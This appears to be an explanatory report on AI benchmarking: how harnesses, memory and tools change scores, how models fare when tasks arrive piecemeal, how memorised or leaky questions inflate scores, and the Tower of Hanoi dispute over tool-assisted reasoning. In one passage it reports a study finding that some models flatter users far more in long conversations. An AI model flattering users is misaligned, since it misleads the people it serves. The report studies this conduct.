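| None | 69.7 per cent | |
| Long-term memory | 75.3 per cent | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0 per cent | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9 per cent | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4 per cent | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0 per cent | +7.3 |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier failures, and the new tool was a command line that also showed the model relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware, software that runs between the model's steps, made the model check its work once more before finishing. The system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads at the start, gained 79 lines of general advice.

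The three helpful parts added a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but all four parts together added only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that memory, middleware and the prompt all pushed the model to re-check its work, so combining them wasted turns. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the full harness.

These differences are small for a benchmark with 89 tasks, where one task is worth 1.1 points. *Terminal-Bench Leaderboard Rankings* found that chance could explain the difference in 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring entries on the benchmark's leaderboard. The order of memory, tools and middleware in the table is therefore uncertain.

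Fan and colleagues tested parts of a harness on more tasks. This table shows some of their results, giving the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed without and with each part. Nemotron-3 is a family of open models from Nvidia, and the number after the name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Part of the harness | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
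| Trimming and summarising old text, 32,000-token window | 9.4 to 21.2 | 6.4 to 55.6 | 12.6 to 63.8 |
| The same, 128,000-token window | 24.8 to 25.2 | 59.8 to 65.8 | 67.4 to 68.6 |
| A written plan that the model keeps updating | 13.6 to 25.2 | 67.8 to 65.8 | 69.0 to 68.6 |
| Special tools for files and searching, as well as a command line | 10.2 to 25.2 | 69.4 to 65.8 | 45.4 to 68.6 |

Trimming old text helped mainly by preventing crashes. Without trimming, a run crashed as soon as the text outgrew the context window, which happened on 79 per cent of the tasks with the small window and 9 per cent with the large one.

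The written plan reduced the share of runs that the weakest model ended before editing any file from 69 to 28 per cent. Planning did not make the two stronger models more accurate, but it cut their costs by about 30 per cent, largely because they took fewer steps to re-check finished edits.

The special tools helped the weakest model because it tended to call tools it had learned in training, whether or not the harness had them. The largest Nemotron did better with only the command line, where it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral needed the special tools here but did 6.7 points better without them on Terminal-Bench. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding harness of about 100 lines that consists of a loop and a command line. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times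 larger, though the tests used different models at different times.

### Whether an improved harness carries over to new tasks

Lin and colleagues developed their harness on the same 89 tasks they used to score it. Three other models also improved with it, by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but they were tested on those same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the researchers did not use to design the harness, GPT-5.4's score rose from 75.2 to 75.6 per cent, or two more issues out of 500, and the model used 12 per cent fewer tokens.

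Wang and colleagues tested this in their equal-budget study, using Lin and colleagues' method without the step that gathers ideas from outside sources. They let an agent try to improve the harness on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version on another ten, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent with both the original harness and the agent's version. They suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

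Rewriting the harness helped much more on unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues gave two models up to 2,000 actions on each public ARC-AGI-3 game, starting from a well-engineered visual harness called VISTA. In one version, the model refined its play with a fixed harness. In the others, the model could either only add to its memory during the game or also write itself new tools and skills.

| Model | Fixed harness | Model can add to memory | Model can also write tools and skills |
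|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Opus 4.8 scored higher with the fully editable harness than with the fixed one on 19 of the 25 games and lower on four. The models wrote programs to compare successive screens, link game states and mark routes. On EdgeBench, a set of longer games, rewriting the harness added only 4 to 6 points.

### Models that build their own harness

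The tools in that experiment only had to work on the game the model was playing. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models could write a harness that also worked on games they hadn't seen. Each model received a nearly empty code repository and wrote a program to play ARC-AGI-3 games by calling the same model. It then revised the program twice, after seeing the records, scores and costs from five development games. The researchers ran every version on 20 other games, which gave the model no feedback for its revisions. They repeated the whole process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 independent lineages.

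Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out games, from 24.5 to 27.3. The 95 per cent interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4. Scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12. The table gives average held-out scores for each combination.

| Model and reasoning effort | First version | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 83 | about 94 |
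| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

GPT-6 Astra and the higher-effort Opus 5 account for about four-fifths of the total improvement. The smaller changes mean little with three lineages per row. Scores from ten runs of one finished harness on the same games had a standard deviation of 4 points.

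Low scores had different causes. Terra and Luna did no better with harnesses that Sol had built, so their low scores came from how they played the games. Sol also scored almost nothing when it played through Sonnet's harnesses, so the problem there was the harnesses.

The models were also poor at choosing when to leave a harness alone. They could have kept the previous version, but all 54 revisions changed the code, with a median of 449 lines added or removed. In one lineage, Sol replaced a chain of linked responses with separate calls and a short memory. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 44.0 to 22.0. Keeping whichever of the three versions did best on the development games would have raised the average held-out gain from 2.8 to 4.5 points. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test.

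Some of the same models do much better in harnesses that people helped to design. Opus 5 at extra-high effort scored 100 on every public game in a harness called Tycho, but averaged 40 on the held-out games in harnesses it built itself. Tycho's designers used the whole public set when choosing among versions, which gave Tycho an advantage. Tycho also keeps a complete record of the game and seems to call the model at least 600 times per game. The harnesses that Opus 5 wrote called the model only 14 to 18 times per game and otherwise relied on code it had written before play began.

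## When do static tests make a system look better than it is?

Notes, tools and extra attempts usually raise a system's score, but other differences between static tests and real use can make it do worse in practice than on the test. A static question contains everything the model needs to answer it, whereas people often explain a job a piece at a time or leave the system to find out what they want. Static questions also stay the same, so a model may have seen them in training, and multiple-choice options can give the answer away.

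### One task spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split about 600 tasks from existing static benchmarks into pieces for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The split version first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the hourly rate, the target and the melting. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece per message. The researchers don't warn the model being tested that more information is coming.

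A model that answers as soon as it has a rate of 20 snowballs an hour and a target of 60 will answer three hours. But 8 snowballs melt each hour, so the right answer is five. To correct itself, the model has to discard its first answer and recalculate with a net rate of 12 an hour.

The researchers tested 15 models, running each task ten times in each format. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores on the six kinds of task.

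| Task | Whole task in one message | Pieces listed in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the pieces came one at a time. The average relative drop was 39 per cent. GPT-4.1's average over the six tasks, for example, fell 27 points, from 76 to 49. The middle column is a control, with the same reworded pieces in a single list. Models kept 95 per cent of their original scores on it, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the piecemeal version. According to the 2026 conference version of the paper, a model could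 answer after every message and got credit for its best answer, even if that was a lucky early guess.

Laban and colleagues divide the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. When GPT-4.1 received the whole task at once, the two percentiles averaged 82 and 68. When it received one piece per message, they averaged 71 and 24, so its bad runs fell much further than its good ones. Across all the models, aptitude fell by 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and unreliability rose by 112 per cent.

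These measures make the loss of ability look small. On a task with a right or wrong answer, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has the same aptitude score, 100, as one that succeeds in all ten. The result means the models could still solve most of the tasks in some conversations, but a user has only one conversation and usually can't tell whether it is one of those.

In the study, models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies whose assumptions they later confused with the user's requirements. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, fell as much as that of the others, and their replies were a third longer on average. Reducing the randomness of the output made single-message results much more consistent, but results in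 the piecemeal conversations still varied by about 30 points.

The drop in performance when a model receives a task in pieces seems to depend on whether each new piece changes the whole answer. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a German document two sentences at a time, they translated it as well as when they had it all at once, because they could add each new translation to what they had already written.

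The simulated users were also simpler than real ones. They never changed their minds, and by the end they had always supplied everything the model needed. Laban and colleagues therefore think that real conversations go worse. On the other hand, splitting a short request into several messages is an artificial way to talk. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when a task came in just two parts, though the researchers had chosen unusually complex tasks.

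### Repeating the test on newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy in such conversations, but less than older ones did. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33 per cent, down from 39 per cent in the earlier test. Some lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

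Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points, followed by Grok 4.5 at 16.4, GPT-4o at 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 at 21.1 and Qwen3-14B at 22.4. The original study's figures imply a loss of 28 points for GPT-4o, so the newer test was easier for the same model. It is therefore fairer to measure progress within the newer study, where Luna lost about 30 per cent less than GPT-4o. The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

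Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, because the edit helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to other software but fell by 13 on code, perhaps because an early draft of a program is worth keeping. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those changes are due to chance, since repeating the edit on 60 selected conversations gave the same kind of result all three times in only 43.

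Other researchers dispute whether the drop reflects a lack of ability at all. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report that a method aimed at this mismatch significantly reduces the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports a similar view. It describes training models to wait until they have enough information before answering, using their own single-message answers as the target. This largely closed the gap for the models tested, which included small Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. If models can learn the missing skill from their own answers, a single-message score does measure something they can do, but it overstates how well they will perform for a user who explains a task gradually.

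### When the model has to ask

A harder kind of test withholds information until the model asks for it. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games that do this, each at five levels of difficulty. In a simple example, the software picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it equals a particular number. The answers to the first two questions always identify the number. The real games hide sets, sequences, trees or networks, and some require the model to infer a rule or a likely cause.

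The researchers also gave four of the seven models a static version of the game, which supplied the answers to every permitted question at once. In another version, the software answered the model's second question falsely and corrected the answer on the next turn. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Model | Model asks its own questions | All answers given at once | Change in points | One answer false, then corrected |
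|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 46.3 | +2.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 42.5 | −3.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 54.8 | +5.6 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 70.8 | −3.4 | 57.6 |

Two models did better when given the information and the other two did worse, so the static version did not consistently overestimate them. A complete set of answers includes many the model doesn't need, and sorting through them may be harder than asking a few good questions. The interactive scores also include failures that have little to do with reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the required format in 316 games, more than half of its failures if the count covers all 2,370 versions of the games.

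The corrected answer lowered the models' scores much more, by 5 to 17 points. The facts in a static question never change, so it can't show that a model has trouble giving up a conclusion when the fact behind it is withdrawn. GPT-4.1 also has to give up an earlier conclusion when the snowballs start to melt.

*Interactive Benchmarks* also includes a puzzle test in which the model reads a short, strange story and has 20 rounds to work out the hidden explanation by asking yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3 Flash solved the most, 30.4 per cent of 46 puzzles, and Qwen3-max the fewest, 4.3 per cent. When six models had to answer from the story alone, none solved any. That rules out memorised solutions, but it doesn't measure how much having to ask questions lowers scores, because the static version left out the facts that the questions would have uncovered.

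On the benchmark's maths problems, static testing made the model look worse than interactive testing did. The 52 problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, and in the interactive version a judge with access to the solution told the model whether individual steps were right. Independent attempts using roughly the same number of tokens scored 20 to 50 per cent lower than the interactive ones. The judge's verdicts reveal information about the solution, so the comparison provides little evidence about someone working on an unsolved problem.

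In a web-page test from the same benchmark, Grok 4.1 Fast's score changed much more with the choice of judge than with interaction. Twenty rounds of yes-or-no feedback raised its score from 53.2 to 57.1 out of 100. Replacing the judge, which wrote the brief, gave the feedback and marked the page, lowered the score from 57.2 to 31.3.

### Remembered questions and revealing options

Fixed questions can leak into training data. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) warn of this for MMLU and the school maths set GSM8K in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by writing GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems matched to GSM8K. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. Memorisation had therefore raised some scores much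 more than others, which also distorts comparisons between models.

The interactive games are harder to memorise because the hidden answer can change each time and the evidence depends on what the model asks. A model could still learn general strategies for them, but those strategies are closer to the ability the games are meant to measure.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a system look better than it is, because the right answer may stand out even to a model that hasn't seen the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models can often choose correctly from the options alone, including on a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

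Matrix puzzles have had the same flaw. RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrices from 2019, made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. Suppose the answer is a large grey circle and the wrong options are a small grey circle, a large black circle and a large grey square. Most options are large, most are grey and most are circles, so a program can find the answer without looking at the grid by picking the most common value of each feature. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) showed that neural networks learned this shortcut and scored far above the one in eight expected from guessing. They produced a corrected set, I-RAVEN, which was later extended to include the larger matrices on which GPT-4's arithmetic failed.

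### Whether static scores still rank models correctly

A test that makes every model look better than it is can still rank the models correctly. Laban and colleagues tested models with the whole task in one message and with one piece per message, and their published scores suggest that the first test mostly ranked the models correctly. Over the five tasks that all 15 models took, the correlation between the models' average scores on the two tests is 0.98, and the correlation between their rankings is 0.90. Without the four weakest models, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.80.

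This seems to conflict with Li, Li and colleagues, who conclude that strong single-message performance doesn't imply robustness in conversation. But they compared each model's single-message rank with how much its score dropped in conversation, and a model's score can drop a lot and still be higher than the others. Grok 4.5 had the best single-message score of their five models but not the smallest drop.

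The agreement is weaker when the interactive test uses different tasks. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares five leading models' rankings on dialogue games with their rankings elsewhere. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none.

| Compared with the dialogue games | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked the same way, out of 10 |
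|---|---|---|
| LMArena, based on users' preferences | 0.60 | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.40 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.20 | 6 |
| BrowseComp | 0.00 | 5 |

Five models are too few to establish any of these relationships. About a quarter of all possible orderings of the five would match the ranking from the games at least as well as GPQA Diamond's does. Much of the disagreement also comes from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which came third in the games but 91st on LMArena.

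Momentè and colleagues tested eight open models on two question sets, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and on dialogue games such as Taboo. Larger models did better on both the question sets and the games, but the gap between large and small models was much wider on most games. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are almost the same size, scored similarly on the question sets but very differently on several games. Scores on working memory tests correlated significantly only with scores on the games. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so some of their memory problems might disappear if they could take notes.

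*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which measures undesirable conduct such as flattery, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between 15 models' behaviour in their first reply and in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th and Claude Opus 4.7 from fifth to 11th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in the longer conversations.

### What notes and tools would repair

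Notes can partly help with scattered requirements. Laban and colleagues repeated every earlier piece in each new message, which recovered 18 per cent of GPT-4o's loss and 31 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. Restating everything once at the end recovered about half, but that version also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, and a real system doesn't know which message will be the last. In both cases the model could already reread the whole conversation, so forgetting was not the main problem. Gathering the requirements into one message and starting a fresh conversation should work better, since the models did almost as well with a list of pieces as with the original task. A harness could do this automatically if its summary left out the model's mistaken assumptions.

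A search engine can find a public fact that the user left out, but not what the user wants. Even for factual questions, retrieval doesn't fully make up for the difficulty of a conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that retrieval improved answers, but every retrieval method worked worse when the question came in pieces than when it was complete. The method that worked best on complete questions lost the most, partly because a fragment of a question makes a poor search query.

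Agents with tools also score lower on later requests. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups. The drop may not come from the conversation itself, because the benchmark's judge doesn't see the results of earlier tool calls and may mark down answers that reuse them.

Scratchpads and tools do not correct a score inflated by memorised questions. Search can inflate it further by finding the answers online. A code interpreter can make multiple-choice maths questions easier to exploit, because a program can try each option in the equation. These are faults in the questions, and the remedy is to write new ones without answer options.

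## Does a tool-assisted score measure the model's own ability?

A tool-assisted score measures what a model and its tools achieve together, and researchers disagree about how much of that to credit to the model. In the best-known dispute, researchers at Apple reported in June 2025 that leading AI models couldn't write out the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle once it reached a moderate size. Critics replied that the same models could write a short program that prints the solution for much larger sizes.

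### Four puzzles without tools

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, and fifteen take 32,767.

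Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose this puzzle over published maths problems because they could make it harder without changing its rules, and because models may have seen the maths problems in training. They also used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap ends of a line. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks in a given order. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

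The models had no tools and had to return the complete list of moves within 64,000 tokens, including their written reasoning. A simulator checked the list, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended reasoning), to their non-reasoning counterparts, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each size 25 times.

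On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on the largest. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared that point, though they had plenty of tokens left.

The models usually went wrong early. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at about move 40 of 255, and with ten disks at about move 100 of 1,023. The number of moves predicted difficulty poorly across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing.

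Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers conclude that models have trouble carrying out a procedure as well as finding one. In case the models had memorized the Hanoi method, the researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping and got a similar result. But the method they supplied for Checker Jumping was a search that tries each possible move and backtracks, which can take far more steps to write out than the solution itself.

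### Why Apple's researchers left tools out

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They wanted to assess how models understand a problem, explore solutions and carry out steps. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory. They compare their critics to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software gives the answer at once, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration. They conclude that tools make AI systems more helpful and raise their scores but do not improve their reasoning.

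The comparison with the student doesn't fit the experiment well. A teacher testing understanding would set a few integrals and give credit for the method, even if the student made a mistake. Once the method is in the prompt, the Hanoi test mainly measures whether a model can follow it for hundreds of steps without error, and people usually leave that kind of work to a computer.

Shojaee and colleagues also question whether a model that can't carry out steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Results on other tasks suggest that a model can use tools well without being able to carry out the steps reliably itself. TRICE-30B, for example, solved APEX competition problems only when it had Python. Shojaee and colleagues accept that testing with tools is informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to work one out.

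### Fifteen disks in under 5,000 tokens

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the solution for fifteen disks. The models answered in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for a statistically strong result.

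Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write out. The last column of this table assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97 per cent |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77 per cent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36 per cent |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2 per cent |
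| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for fifteen disks, so a score of zero at that size is no evidence about its reasoning. But the limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. Lawsen first assumed that models rewrite the full list at every step, which would use up the tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. After commenters pointed out that models write the list only once, Lawsen corrected the limit to 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen then suggested that models choose to cut long answers short, which at least one did "to avoid making this too long". That would explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move at move 40. Apple's researchers have since dropped the sizes above 12 disks.

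Small slips could explain some of the failures. A model that makes its first mistake around move 100 on average has an error rate of about 1 per cent per move, which would give it only an 8 per cent chance of completing eight disks. But the same rate would give it a 73 per cent chance with five disks, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every time. Errors therefore seem to become more frequent in larger puzzles, as Guo and colleagues found in puzzles about reordering items. When Apple's researchers reran DeepSeek R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, it failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18 per cent of the puzzles with randomness.

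The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the comment a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen says it was meant as satire but turned out to be indistinguishable from papers people submit in earnest. Claude Opus wrote most of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, used the admission to dismiss the comment. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus wrote that Apple's findings still looked "basically correct".

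The joke made at least one sound objection, that six or more pairs can't complete the River Crossing puzzle with a boat that holds three. Apple's main text gives three as the boat size for larger puzzles, so the researchers would have marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. In the comments on *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post by Lawrence Chan of METR, a reader noticed that Apple's appendix mentions a boat for three only for up to five pairs. Chan accepted that the researchers might have used a bigger boat for more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the puzzle to five pairs, and say that most of the failures began at three pairs.

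### The retests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each set-up. To remove the limit on length, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, each request starting from the position reached so far. The model still failed with about eight or more disks. Two copies taking turns did worse. They struggled with four or more disks, and often moved disks legally back and forth without getting nearer to the solution.

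On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model did far better. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

The retest makes it unlikely that the length of the answer caused the failures at eight disks. It doesn't show that the model couldn't plan, because each new request left out the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out from a half-finished position which part of the recursion it was in. Discarding reasoning between moves lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and it may have lowered the score here too. Splitting up the list also leaves the risk of a mistake unchanged, since every move still has to be right.

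Chan had a different objection, which applies however well models can list moves. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Chan grants that a language model may lack the generalised reasoning Apple's researchers mean, but says one with a simple code interpreter has it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT come with an interpreter, and Chan asks why anyone should judge the model without it. Chan also thinks a model shows good judgement when it writes less on very long puzzles, because it recognises its limits and looks for another way.

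Marcus is talking about language models on their own. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Marcus hopes for a system that combines the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the power of modern computers. Neither Chan nor Marcus objects to combining reasoning with computation, but Marcus doubts that a language model can do the reasoning.

One commenter on Chan's post pointed out that children solve the puzzle with a toy in front of them, which is a different task from writing a perfect list of moves from a description. The toy records where the disks are, which helps the child in the same way that the movable figures helped the students who took Raven's matrices.

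### When a notebook becomes part of the mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that thinking can extend beyond the head. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) summarises their example of a person with Alzheimer's who writes things down in a notebook and looks them up when needed. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of the person's thinking because it does the job that memory does for other people. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes them on "a coupled system", in which a person and an object influence each other and together produce the person's behaviour.

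Clark and Chalmers don't count every useful object as part of the mind. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give three conditions: the object must be reliably available and easy to access, and the person must trust it without checking. They argue that a language model used well fails the last condition because its answers need checking, and they describe such a model as "consulted, not extended". They also report that Clark, with Smart and Clowes, has since argued that language models with a retrieval system resemble the extended mind in how people build and use them.

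Other researchers apply the idea to the model itself, with the model in place of the person and its files in place of the notebook. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the context window as the model's working memory and its parameters as long-term memory, with the harness adding a notebook. Mainen says that a transformer with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, provided it consults the files. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini was not an extended system in the runs where it used up its budget answering from memory.

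*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes that a memory store can count as the model's own working memory if reading and writing take little time compared with a reasoning step and the harness is set up to consult it. A store inside the agent's process takes about 100 microseconds to reach and qualifies. One across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, and the model consults it as an external tool. Speed matters for a system that looks things up constantly, but it has little bearing on what a score measures, because the model should give the same answers with either store if both hold the same notes and it has time to read them.

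Critics of the extended mind thesis say it mistakes being closely connected to the mind for being part of it. A pianist depends on the piano throughout a performance, they argue, but the piano isn't part of the pianist's mind. A benchmark score can't settle this dispute because it is compatible with both views. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice that affects performance, and makes no claim about where the mind ends.

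Zhou and colleagues also borrow the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's idea that a useful aid often changes the task instead of strengthening the person's existing ability. A shopping list doesn't improve the shopper's memory, but it replaces recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them. Similarly, in the Hanoi dispute, an interpreter replaces listing 32,767 moves with writing a few lines of code. Success at one is weak evidence about the other, so the move list and the Lua function test different abilities and their results don't conflict.

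### A calculator, a notebook and a set of hints

François Chollet's position falls between that of Apple's researchers and the extended mind thesis. He objects to harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 but not to general settings, which implies that ability is general skill without task-specific help. A commenter on Chan's post describes Chollet's related test for artificial general intelligence, which is met when people find it extremely hard to design tests on which humans do much better than machines.

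The three positions give different verdicts on the same aids.

| Aid | Ability of the model alone (Apple's researchers) | General skill without task-specific help (Chollet) | Ability of the coupled system (Clark and Chalmers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Excluded | Allowed if it is a general tool available on every task | Part of the system if the model reliably uses it |
| Notebook that starts empty | Allowed in the context window, unclear for a file | Allowed | Part of the system if the model consults it |
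| Harness containing hints | Excluded | Excluded | Part of the system if the hints are always available and trusted |

Apple's position is hardest to apply to the notebook. The researchers let models write out their reasoning, so they didn't test unaided internal computation. They object to software that carries out the steps, and a file of the model's own notes doesn't carry out any. To be consistent, they would probably have to allow the notebook.

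The calculator is a problem for the coupled-system position, because access to a tool isn't enough to form a coupled system. When Llama-3.2-3B needed its calculator and didn't call it, the model and calculator hardly formed one, even though the tester had provided the tool. Chollet's position doesn't have this problem, because it treats not using an available tool as a lack of skill.

Hints are the hardest case for the coupled-system position. Margondai and colleagues' three conditions can be met no matter who wrote the notebook, so the harness that ARC Prize built to replay human players' moves would qualify. The combined system can finish those games, but it would be useless on a new one, and its perfect score would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of skill.

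### Help that supplies part of the answer

In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) gave models parts of the answer to find out which steps they couldn't do. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. To find that she earns $18, a model has to add, subtract and multiply. If it failed, it received a version of the question that said Janet uses seven eggs. The next version also said that nine were left.

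A larger model split the questions into steps and solved each one. The researchers then tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. All six scored higher with help, especially on the two harder sets, where they had solved 18 to 46 per cent of the questions unaided. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the researchers counted a question as solved if the model got any of its versions right.

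An and colleagues say the higher scores do not reflect improved capability. When they replaced the partial answers with uninformative text, accuracy fell from 100 to about 12 per cent across three models. They cite this as evidence that the effect is distinct from information leakage, but it shows more directly that the models depended on the numbers they had received and that a new layout without those numbers helped little.

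A model with a scratchpad could add three and four and write seven in its context window. If the seven had been supplied instead, the text would be identical, but the model would not have done the addition. Equipment such as a scratchpad helps a system do the work that a test is meant to measure, whereas a supplied answer replaces part of that work.

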